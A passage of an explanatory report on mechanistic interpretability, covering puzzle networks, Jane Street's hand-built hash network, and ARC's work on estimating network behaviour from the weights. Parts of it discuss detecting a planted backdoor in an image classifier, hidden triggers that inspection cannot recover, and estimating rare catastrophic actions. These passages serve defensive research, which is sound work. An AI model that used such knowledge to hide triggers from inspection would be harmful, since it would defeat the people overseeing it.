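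The method also distinguished GPT-2 from Pythia, two families of language models that earlier studies had found to use different circuits for completing a sentence with the right name. The average score was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. But to make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts lay outside its circuit, and they relied on the earlier studies for this. If a network has many valid circuits, as Méloux and colleagues found, the result could depend on which one the researcher starts from.

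Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use the weights to compare networks. The weights can't be compared directly because, as with the digit classifier, different weights can give the same function. Comparing outputs on a dataset avoids this problem but misses any difference that appears only on other inputs. Their method requires networks whose units multiply two weighted sums together instead of applying ReLU. Each network is then a polynomial, and two polynomials are the same if their coefficients match.

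Two networks can compute the same function with different weights and even different numbers of units. For example, one network can compute x² − y² with a single unit that multiplies (x + y) by (x − y), while another uses two units to compute x² and y² and subtracts the second from the first. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare networks by measuring the angle between the coefficients of the functions they compute. The resulting score, called tensor similarity, is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's.

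Tensor similarity showed that a network learning modular addition kept reorganising its frequencies well after its accuracy on new pairs had become perfect. Accuracy alone would have suggested that learning was over. In another test, researchers trained an image classifier to label any house number with a small black diamond on it as a 9. Tensor similarity revealed this backdoor, while comparing outputs on normal images did not.

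The method's strictness is a drawback when only some inputs matter. If x can only be 0 or 1, then x and x² are always equal, but their tensor similarity is zero because they differ as polynomials. The score also can't distinguish between different methods of computing the same function. A network that sorts and a network that counts would score 1 if their outputs always matched, so a researcher would have to compare their parts to find the difference.

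## Can researchers recover a hidden rule from a network they did not choose?

The researchers who explained modular addition had chosen the task themselves, and they knew from its mathematics which patterns to look for. Their success shows that the methods can work but not how often, since researchers seldom report on the networks they gave up on. Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), calls such work "streetlight interpretability", after the story of a man who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there.

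In February 2023 Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, made up two labelling rules, trained a small network on each, and published the networks without the rules. He offered a prize for each network to solvers who could find its rule and explain, with evidence, how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn won both prizes after about 24 working hours on each network. Casper acknowledges that both networks were toys, but the solvers had not chosen them.

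### The MNIST network

One rule split the MNIST images into two classes of roughly equal size, labelled 0 and 1. Casper trained a small convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image, to predict these labels. The network had 200 units in its last hidden layer and labelled 95.58 per cent of test images correctly. Casper told solvers that one sentence could describe the rule and gave them an MNIST image of the digit 1 as a hint.

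Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They treated each image as a point with 200 coordinates, one for each unit's activation. Two directions captured about 90 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a V when plotted along them. The images that the network put in class 0 sat at the corner of the V, and those in class 1 lay along its arms.

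The network therefore seemed to output 1 for two separate reasons. To find them, the solvers used feature visualization to generate an image for each unit. Many of the images showed either a 1 or its negative, and the two kinds of unit matched the two arms. When the solvers added the hint image to the plot, it was the farthest point on one arm. Its negative, made by changing each brightness x to 1 − x, fell on the other arm.

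In their final account, 48 units detect similarity to the 1, 31 detect similarity to its negative, and the other 121 are dead. If either group of detectors is active enough, the network answers 1, and otherwise it answers 0. To turn this into a rule, they gave each image the score

s = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5)

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and cᵢ is the brightness of the same pixel in the hint image. Images with a high or low score go in class 1, and those in between go in class 0. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2 per cent of images. The network itself made mistakes on more than 4 per cent of test images, so the solvers did not expect a simple rule to do much better.

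### Two formulas for nearly the same rule

Casper's actual rule instead used the L1 distance between each image and the hint image, which is the sum of the absolute differences in pixel brightness, Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ|. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and those at a medium distance got 0.

The two formulas almost coincide. Suppose every pixel of the hint image is either black (c = 0) or white (c = 1). At a black pixel the difference is x, and at a white one it is 1 − x. The expression c − 2x(c − 0.5) gives both results, so

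distance = Σcᵢ − 2Σxᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5) = constant − 2s

For four pixels with c = 1, 1, 0, 0 and an image with x = 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0, the distance is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0 = 1 and the score is 0.45 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.5. Subtracting twice the score from the constant, which is 2 here, gives the same distance, 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. A medium distance therefore means a medium score. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the solvers' cut-offs for class 0 were scores of about −68 and −30, or distances about 136 and 61 above the constant.

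A real MNIST digit also has some grey pixels, mostly at the edges of the stroke, where the formulas differ. If c and x are both 0.6, the true difference is zero, but the expression gives 0.48. These pixels are a small part of the image, so the solvers' rule and Casper's give nearly all images the same label.

The formula also shows that "similar to a 1" is a loose description. The score is the image's overlap with the hint image minus half the image's total brightness. A thin digit with a total brightness of 50 therefore scores at least −25, whatever its shape, and counts as close to the 1 under the rule. A completely black image scores zero, so it also counts as close. Someone who knew only that the network had "1 detectors" would get these cases wrong.

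### Testing the explanation by swapping activations

In their first ablation, the solvers expected that setting the detectors to zero would remove their effect. But when they zeroed the 31 units that detect the negative, almost every image moved into class 1. These units had values below zero when they detected nothing, so raising them to zero had much the same effect as a detection.

They then replaced each activation with the lowest value the unit took anywhere in the dataset. This time the results matched the explanation. On images that resembled the negative, ablating the negative detectors reduced agreement with the original labels to chance (50 per cent), while ablating the 1 detectors changed almost nothing. On images that resembled the 1, the effects were reversed.

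They then used a stricter test from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Any explanation of a network implies that some differences between inputs don't matter. For example, if a unit only checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). Causal scrubbing makes every swap the explanation allows at once and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains. The test avoids the problem with zeros because the replacements are activations the network actually produces.

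The test on the MNIST network replaced units' activations with their activations on other images. For the 121 units judged dead, it used random images. For detectors that should have been off, it used other images on which they should also have been off, and for detectors that should have been on, it used images with a similar score. Between 93 and 94 per cent of the labels stayed the same. Swaps that destroyed all the relevant information would have left about half unchanged, so the explanation covers most of the network's behaviour on MNIST.

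The test does not show that the 121 units are dead. They may only be silent, because the test used nothing but MNIST images.

A high score also cannot confirm the exact rule. Redwood Research warns that when two features are highly correlated in the dataset, causal scrubbing will accept a detector of one as a detector of the other. The L1 distance and the solvers' score are an extreme case. The method can also score explanations harshly. Redwood Research tested its own account of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. The account scored 88 per cent when it made two claims about the mechanism and 72 per cent when it made three. One of the researchers later admitted to being confused about what such scores mean.

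Casper later regretted the hint, because it let one person find the rule by trying things out on the network, without studying its internals. But he is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. This is plausible, since the hint image was the most extreme point on one arm of the V, and anyone who looked up that point would have found the image. Other researchers later solved the challenge from the weights alone, using a bilinear network.

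### The transformer that did not learn the rule

Casper's second network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 112. The secret rule starts with z = 0 and changes it in four steps:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, and add the remainder minus 5.
4. If x + y < 133 and z is now below −3, add 5.5.

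The label is 1 if z is at least 0 at the end, and 0 otherwise. For x = 30 and y = 20, the first step does nothing, because 900 is more than 894. The second subtracts 2. The third rounds 30^1.5 down to 164, which leaves a remainder of 4, so it subtracts 1. That makes z = −3. The fourth step does not apply, so the label is 0. If y is 21 instead, the first step adds 3, so z is 0 and the label is 1.

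When x is 30, the procedure reduces to outputting 1 whenever y is 21 or more. A network could learn this without computing any squares or roots. Casper trained the transformer on half of the 12,769 pairs, about 56 for each value of x, which is enough to locate most of the points where the answer switches fairly closely.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had done something like this. When they replaced its attention, which varies with the input, with a fixed average, 92.9 per cent of its answers stayed the same. In this simplified version, the answer depends mainly on two sums. Each sum adds one number looked up for x to another looked up for y, and the network answers 1 if both sums exceed their thresholds. Four lists of 114 numbers reproduced 91.5 per cent of the original network's answers. When they applied causal scrubbing to the original network, its accuracy fell from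 98.6 to 94.1 per cent.

Nothing in these lists corresponds to a square root or to division by 8. The solvers argued that nobody could read the secret rule from the weights because the network had memorised the shapes of the two regions and filled in the gaps. The solvers had not found the rule, so Casper could have refused them the prize, but he declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk".

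Work on tasks such as modular addition encourages the belief that networks discover compact programs, and he thinks this belief is harmful. If most networks instead interpolate, meaning they label new points by their similarity to known ones, researchers will rarely find anything as neat as the clock algorithm. He therefore expects researchers to make very limited progress in thoroughly explaining larger networks on tasks nobody selected for the purpose. He also sees a problem for the hope that people could learn new science by reading trained networks, because even an excellent explanation of this transformer would not have taught anyone the rule behind its data.

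The solvers reply that they set out to explain the network, and that knowing the secret rule would not improve predictions of what it does. This seems right, because the network makes mistakes that a rule it never learned cannot explain. But the reply only supports interpretability as a way to understand networks. It does not address Casper's point about learning from them.

A later analysis of the same transformer challenges the contrast between programs and interpolation. It describes the network as working row by row, with one row for each value of x. The correct labels in each row follow one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. Some units push the answer towards 1 or 0 on the left or right part of a row, and combinations of these pushes produce the patterns. Four of the 1,024 units, selected by hand, reproduced 98.7 per cent of the network's answers. On this account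 the network follows a procedure that people can understand, and interpolates only to decide where the labels in each row switch.

This account also helps explain why the network learned the irregular remainders well but made mistakes along the curved boundaries, a question Casper considered unsolved. The remainder depends only on x, so the network can store its effect once for each row and learn it from dozens of examples. A switching point on a curve also depends on y, and the examples determine it only approximately.

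The two explanations differ on attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought its variation was mostly noise. In the later analysis, restoring the normal behaviour of just two of the eight attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, raised agreement with the original network from 92.9 to 98.9 per cent. If those heads do carry important information about y, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's explanation scored well under causal scrubbing despite missing it. The later researcher is not certain of being right either.

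One awkward rule and one network are not enough to show how common interpolation is. The modular addition network learned a compact method from only 30 per cent of its pairs, although it had weight decay and a task with a much simpler structure.

### A network that computes a hash

The trading firm Jane Street published a different kind of puzzle in February 2025. It released a network with all its weights and one example input, "vegetable dog", for which the output was 0. Almost every other input also produced 0. Jane Street did not explain what the network was for, and at first it wasn't sure anyone could find out.

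The network takes up to 55 characters and has 2,721 layers of weights, according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026). All the weights are whole numbers, which training would almost never produce, so solvers could quickly see that someone had designed it by hand. A university student named Alex, whose attempt Jane Street recounts, began with the last two layers. They check whether 16 numbers equal 16 stored targets. For a number v and a target t, the test is

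h = max(0, v − t − 1) − 2 max(0, v − t) + max(0, v − t + 1)

The first target is 199, and the test works as follows for nearby values.

| v | max(0, v − 200) | max(0, v − 199) | max(0, v − 198) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 199 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 201 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The final unit adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is on only if all of them are 1.

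The rest of the network was much harder. Alex spent hours looking for readable circuits and found none that helped. He then treated the network as a huge set of equations and tried to have a computer solve for the input. He shrank the problem from about 2 million units to 75,000 by merging units that only passed values along, but the solver never finished. A different type of solver reduced a later version to 20,000 variables and got no further.

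Alex made his breakthrough by thinking about what the puzzle's designer would want, which was a function that nobody could run backwards. The standard example is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code from which the text is hard to recover. Alex had noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times, and according to ChatGPT, many common hash functions work in 32 blocks. He computed several hashes of the same text, compared them with the activations in the second-to-last layer, and found that the MD5 hash matched.

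This explanation was slightly wrong, because the network's hash differed from the real MD5 for inputs of more than 32 characters. Alex spent two days tracing the difference to the first seven layers, which stored the input's length incorrectly. He hoped this flaw would help him solve the puzzle, but Jane Street told him it was an accident.

Alex now knew what the network computed and which hash would turn it on, but not which text had that hash, so he had to guess. The puzzle contained small hints that the answer was two lower-case English words, and he had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success. He found the answer with a longer list. It was "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton.

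Understanding the mechanism made this search practical, since a computer can calculate MD5 far faster than it can run the network. But the search succeeded only because the trigger was easy to guess. If the trigger had been 20 random lower-case letters, a computer testing a trillion texts a second would have needed about 630 million years to try every possibility.

For short inputs, Alex had all four abilities set out at the start of this report, but they were not enough to identify the input that would trigger the network. Casper had hoped that studying a network's internals could expose hidden triggers that ordinary testing would miss. In a network like this one, people could see that a trigger exists and still be unable to find it. This example does not show whether training ever produces such a mechanism, and a trained network has no designer whose intentions a solver could guess. Jane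 Street's next puzzle used a trained network, but solvers only had to put its shuffled layers back in order, as *I Dropped a Neural Net* describes.

### Ten symbols, four ways to count them

The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, also publishes networks for others to explain, in a series called *Mech Interp Puzzles*. The April 2026 puzzle, *Max of List*, used two transformers that find the largest number in a list. The May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens*, used a transformer with 9,600 parameters, fewer than the digit classifier has. It receives ten letters, each from a to j, and outputs how many different letters there are. Solvers knew the rule this time and had to find how the network carries it out. By August the lab had posted no official solutions, but one solver had published a detailed analysis, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*.

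A programmer would treat all ten letters alike. According to this analysis, the network divides them into four groups and handles each group with a different attention head in its second layer:

- One head checks for b and adds one to the count if it is present.
- Another does the same for f.
- A third counts a, d, g and h. Heads in the first layer mark every later position (except those holding b or f) once one of these letters has appeared, so the last marked position has the full record.
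- The fourth counts c, e, i and j by a kind of subtraction. It normally pushes the answer towards a low count, and each of these letters weakens the push. The score behind it falls from 19.2 with none of the four letters to 3.6 with all of them.

When the solver replaced one head's output with that head's average output, accuracy fell to zero on inputs that contained the head's letters and stayed at 100 per cent on inputs that did not. This is unusually clear evidence that the heads divide the letters into groups, but weaker evidence about the mechanism inside each group. Each layer has only four heads for ten letters, which may be why the network needs more than one method. Nothing in the task explains why b and f have separate heads while the other eight letters share two. Another network trained from different starting weights might group the letters differently.

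## At what size does full understanding break down?

The people who solved these puzzles had no agreed measure of when an explanation was complete. ARC, which published the AlgZoo networks in January 2026, has proposed two numerical standards. By those standards, ARC more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters but not one with 432, only a thirtieth the size of the digit classifier.

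### Finding the second-largest number

Both networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 7, 3, 5, the right answer is position 4, where the 5 is. The networks are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. At each step, the hidden units receive the new number x and their own previous activations h:

new h = ReLU(Wₕh + Wₓx)

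After the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden activations into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has no biases, so one with d hidden units that reads n numbers has d² + d + nd parameters. ARC tests the networks on lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version |
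|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 16 + 4 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 256 + 16 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden units |

The smallest handmade network is easy to run by hand. Its two hidden units, a and b, start at zero and change at each step as follows:

new a = max(0, x − a + b)

new b = max(0, −x + a − b)

The score for position 1 is a − b, and the score for position 2 is b − a.

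| Input | After the first number | After the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | a = 3, b = 0 | a = max(0, 1 − 3) = 0, b = max(0, −1 + 3) = 2 | (−2, 2) | position 2 |
| (1, 3) | a = 1, b = 0 | a = max(0, 3 − 1) = 2, b = max(0, −3 + 1) = 0 | (2, −2) | position 1 |

Both answers are correct, since the second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. For any two numbers x₁ and x₂, the network subtracts each from the other to get the scores x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂. We therefore have all four abilities set out at the start of this report.

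### Two ways to score an explanation

The trained networks make mistakes, and ARC wants an explanation to account for how often they do. It therefore treats an explanation of a network's performance as a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of the network's average behaviour deduced from its weights. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers.

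ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that takes a string of n bits. Suppose a rough analysis of the weights gives an estimated average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the network's structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest. To reach a mechanistic estimate of 1, we would need a reason why the network always outputs 1.

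ARC's first standard compares the errors of sampling and mechanistic estimation for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on a small network. Running the 432-parameter network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so running it on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million, which a laptop can do almost instantly. A sample of that size typically estimates the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate must be at least as close with no more computation.

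Someone could pass this test by measuring the accuracy first and writing the answer into the explanation. ARC therefore averages the error over many networks, produced either by retraining from different random starting weights or by adding noise to one network's weights.

ARC expects that good explanations could eventually work far better than sampling for estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose a network takes a catastrophic action only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The action has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

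The second standard, surprise accounting, is stricter. It measures coincidences in bits. One bit is as surprising as correctly guessing a coin toss, and 11 bits is as surprising as a 1-in-2,048 event. The total adds the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on to whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. Training has to find weights that fit together unusually well, and a full explanation should not need more coincidences than training had to produce.

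Nobody can measure the bits of optimization directly. ARC uses the storage size of the weights as an upper limit, which would be 320 bits for 10 weights of 32 bits each.

### Forty bits for ten parameters

The trained 10-parameter network resembles the handmade one, but its weights are less tidy. After rescaling the units, which doesn't change what the network computes, ARC found that its input weights were exactly +1 and −1. The handmade network's recurrent weights are also +1 and −1, but the trained network's positive recurrent weights are at least 1 and its negative ones are between −1 and 0.

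An example with invented weights shows why the network still works. Suppose the recurrent weights into each unit are −0.8 and 1.2 instead of −1 and 1. If the first number is positive, the final activations are

a = max(0, x₂ − 0.8x₁)

b = max(0, 1.2x₁ − x₂)

When x₂ lies between 0.8x₁ and 1.2x₁, both units are on, and b − a = 2x₁ − 2x₂. The two deviations cancel, so the network still compares the numbers correctly. Outside this range only one unit is on, but the numbers are far enough apart to compare easily.

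The network has six linear regions, three where the first number is positive and three where it is negative. The right answer changes along the line where the two numbers are equal, which runs through only the two regions in which both units are on. In those regions, the trained network's cancellation is accurate to about 1 part in 2,048. ARC deduced from this that the network should be wrong for about one input in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

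| What the explanation checks | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which number has the larger coefficient in each of the 4 outer regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 in each of the 2 middle regions | 2 × 11 = 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains after these checks. ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits of optimization, since it probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions almost equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

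The total depends partly on how concisely someone writes the explanation. The four comparisons in the outer regions follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights. In the example, when only b is on, the network compares 1.2x₁ with x₂, and 1.2 is one of those weights. Leaving out the redundant checks would reduce the total to 36 bits.

### Why the same method fails for larger networks

ARC explained the 10-parameter network by checking its linear regions one by one. The 432-parameter network has 16 units that can each be on or off at each of 10 steps, which gives 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible on-off patterns. Many of these can never occur, but ARC expects the number of regions to grow exponentially with depth, which in a recurrent network means the number of steps. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights take up 13,824 bits. If every region added even one bit of surprise, an explanation covering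 more than 13,824 regions would have more bits of surprise than the weights take up. Checking every region would also take far more computation than sampling.

The 32-parameter network was already too deep for ARC to accept a region-by-region explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduced the calculations and the surprise. It produced two estimates, one requiring less computation than the other, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less certain about the stricter standard and says only that it "more-or-less" has a full understanding.

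For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead, and found that units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. With weights rounded to whole numbers, they change at each step as follows:

new unit 2 = max(0, unit 2 + unit 4)

new unit 4 = max(0, x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest input, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. Their sum is therefore the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Three more units build on these two:

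new unit 7 = max(0, unit 2 + unit 4 − x)

new unit 6 = max(0, unit 2 − x)

new unit 1 = max(0, unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x)

The activations for the list 4, 7, 3, 5 are as follows.

| Latest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the largest so far. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and unit 1 leaves out the number before that. In the last row, unit 7's activation is 2 because the latest number, 5, is 2 less than the largest, 7. Unit 1 leaves out the 7, and its activation of 0 means that no other number is larger than 5, so 5 is the second-largest.

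A network with one such measure for every position could always find the answer this way. ARC's handmade network does, but it needs 22 hidden units. The trained network has only 16, so it cannot be a copy. Most of the 11 units that ARC has not explained are densely connected, and ARC could not match them to units in the handmade network. The trained weights are also only close to whole numbers, and the resulting errors matter more in units that depend on several others.

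ARC therefore has a good account of five units and a short procedure for a different network, but no adequate estimate of how often this network is right. ARC has set an open challenge to match sampling on this network, and believes that doing so would be "a major research breakthrough".

ARC has not found an exact size at which understanding fails, because it reports no substantial work on networks between 32 and 432 parameters. Size is also not the only factor, since researchers can describe most of the units in the modular addition network, which has about 500 times as many parameters as ARC's largest example here.

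### Two attempts by readers

ARC also posted its challenge on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers, and two readers tried to explain the 432-parameter network. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The signals these units receive from the previous step are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, though only about 95 per cent in some cases. It left most of the other units unexplained and did not show how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

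The other reader, martin keane, simplified the inputs by setting all but the two largest numbers to zero. The network then answered correctly every time. It seemed to encode the answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. Removing almost any unit badly damaged its accuracy. On these simplified lists, the pattern of active units was fairly stable after a large number appeared, so the network could be treated as a single linear function for each placement of the largest and second-largest numbers. Ten positions give 90 such functions.

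Ninety functions are much easier to study than 10⁴⁸ possible patterns. But the network makes no mistakes on the simplified lists, so an explanation that covers only those lists cannot predict the network's errors on ordinary lists, 4.7 per cent of which it gets wrong. Neither reader produced a mechanistic estimate, which would require deducing such regularities from the weights instead of observing them by running the network. In May 2026, ARC still described estimation for trained networks as challenging, even for tiny models.

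### Proofs instead of estimates

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a related standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They score an explanation by the minimum accuracy it can guarantee for the network and by the length of the proof. Trying every possible input proves the exact accuracy, but that proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that guarantees nearly the same accuracy.

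Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that find the largest number in a list, using 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave better guarantees. Wu and colleagues later used the same approach to compare explanations of the permutation networks.

The main difficulty was that many small errors with no apparent pattern added up. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to an error of 1. If the terms are independent and evenly spread over that range, their sum is typically only about 0.06. A mechanistic estimate can treat the terms as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so it can stay accurate where a proof guarantees almost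 nothing. But the estimate comes with no guarantee, and it will be wrong if the terms are related.

### Random networks, where estimation works

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, deals with ordinary layered ReLU networks with random weights. ARC tries to estimate the average of each output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

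The first layer is easy to analyze. If a unit has weights of 3 and 4 on two independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, its total is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If z is this total, the average of max(0, z) is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normally distributed. Those inputs are also correlated, since they all depend on the same original inputs. ARC's method, called cumulant propagation, passes a statistical summary from layer to layer. The summary includes each unit's average activation and the covariances between units, which measure how their activations vary together. It can also include third and higher cumulants, which describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. Including more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

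ARC's best algorithms beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. They sometimes reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In theory, the advantage grows in proportion to the width of the network. With about as much arithmetic as N sample runs, the method also sometimes estimated the probabilities of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N to within 30 per cent. Sampling would usually have found no examples of such events.

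These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. The algorithms also perform worse as networks get deeper.

The method's most important limitation is that it doesn't cover trained networks. In a wide random network, activations stay close to a normal distribution, so a few low-order corrections are enough. Training can make particular higher-order relationships important, and an estimator would have to identify and track them. ARC hopes to start with an explanation of the random network and update it at every training step. The AlgZoo networks are also recurrent, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder because reusing the same weights can create structure by chance.

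### Did the contest entries read the weights?

ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, turned this problem into the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average activation of each unit. According to AIcrowd, the main score, where lower is better, is the squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. That share has a minimum value so that inaccurate methods can't win by using very little compute. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

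In the first main round, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. That round used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, much deeper than the ones in ARC's paper.

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a typical entry. The program runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs, which are chosen without using the weights and spread more evenly in all directions than random inputs would be. It calculates the first layer exactly and estimates the rest only by running the network. Its score was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary random sampling. A factor of about 1.5 of that gain came from a faster way to multiply matrices, which reduced the compute used without changing the estimates.

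Other contestants combined sampling with information from the weights. jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published methods with the help of a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. One team corrected its sampled averages with a mechanistic estimate for an earlier layer, which reduced the error by 17.6 per cent. Several teams saved computation by skipping units that never switched on in a trial run. Another entrant used trial runs of 1,024 inputs and found that skipping units active only a few times did little harm, but raising the cut-off to 16 activations doubled the error. Units that are rarely active in a small sample can therefore still affect the average.

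Methods that used only the weights did worse in this round. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an entry that passes averages, covariances and other statistics through all 32 layers without running the network on any input. Its score was about three times worse than that of random sampling. Pepper's measurements also showed that even with the true averages and covariances at every layer, which no contestant could know, such a method would improve on sampling's score by no more than a factor of two.

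Two entries at the top of the public ranking had errors lower than any published method could explain, and the organisers removed them in a final recalculation. As of August, the new leader had not published a method. jamesrahenry guesses that the method gives fixed inputs a different importance for each network.

For the second round, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant propagation more competitive. Tests by jamesrahenry provide some evidence that this should help. A simple weight-based method and ordinary sampling did about equally well at the first round's network size, but at a width of 1,024, sampling did not overtake the weight-based method until the networks had at least 48 layers.

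In September 2026, at least one entry in or near the top ten worked from the weights. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes an estimator that passes averages, covariances and third cumulants through the network without sampling. It scored about 200 times better than sampling. The leading entries scored better still, but 504aldo did not know how they worked.

Published entries therefore support ARC's expectation for wide, fairly shallow networks but not for narrower, deeper ones. The networks in both rounds were random, so they contained no learned procedure to find. A good estimate for one of them shows that someone can track its statistics accurately, but not that the same statistics would reveal what training adds to a network.

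### Do these standards measure understanding?

One might object that ARC asks for more than understanding. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate how often it will fail to start, let alone do so with less work than turning the key a few hundred times. In this everyday sense, we understand the five units that track the largest numbers in the 432-parameter network. Someone who also understood the other 11 might still be unable to use that knowledge to make an accurate estimate.

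In another way, the standards are weaker, because an estimator can meet the first one even if nobody knows why it works. Tracking fourth cumulants in full took too much computation for 504aldo's entry, so it used a single number per layer to recover most of their effect. This halved the error, but 504aldo calls why it works an open question. A language model also wrote all the code.

ARC does not aim for human understanding. It expects most networks to contain structures too complex for people to grasp fully. ARC would accept an explanation as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, as long as an algorithm could use it to make good estimates. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

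This answers the objection by changing the goal. If ARC succeeds, we will be able to predict a network's behaviour without running it, the second of the four abilities, but we may still not know what its parts do or have a short description of its procedure. Such predictions could be enough for ARC's purpose of detecting rare and dangerous behaviour that sampling would miss. The difficulty with 432 parameters therefore shows that a correct account of several units can leave us unable to say how often the network will fail, but it does not prove that people cannot understand such a network in the everyday sense.

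In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says the approach rests on two bets. The first, which the director considers very likely to be right, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, so a computer could search for explanations much as training searches for weights. The director gives the second bet a less than even chance of being right, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

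## Do networks designed or decomposed to be readable solve the problem?

ARC and the puzzle solvers studied each network as it was. Other researchers build networks whose weights are easier to read, or look for better ways to divide existing weights into parts.

### Multiplication in place of ReLU

In a ReLU network, an exact picture of a deeper unit holds only within one linear region, and the digit classifier may have billions of regions. Bilinear networks have no such regions because nothing in them switches on or off. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them:

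h = (w · x)(v · x)

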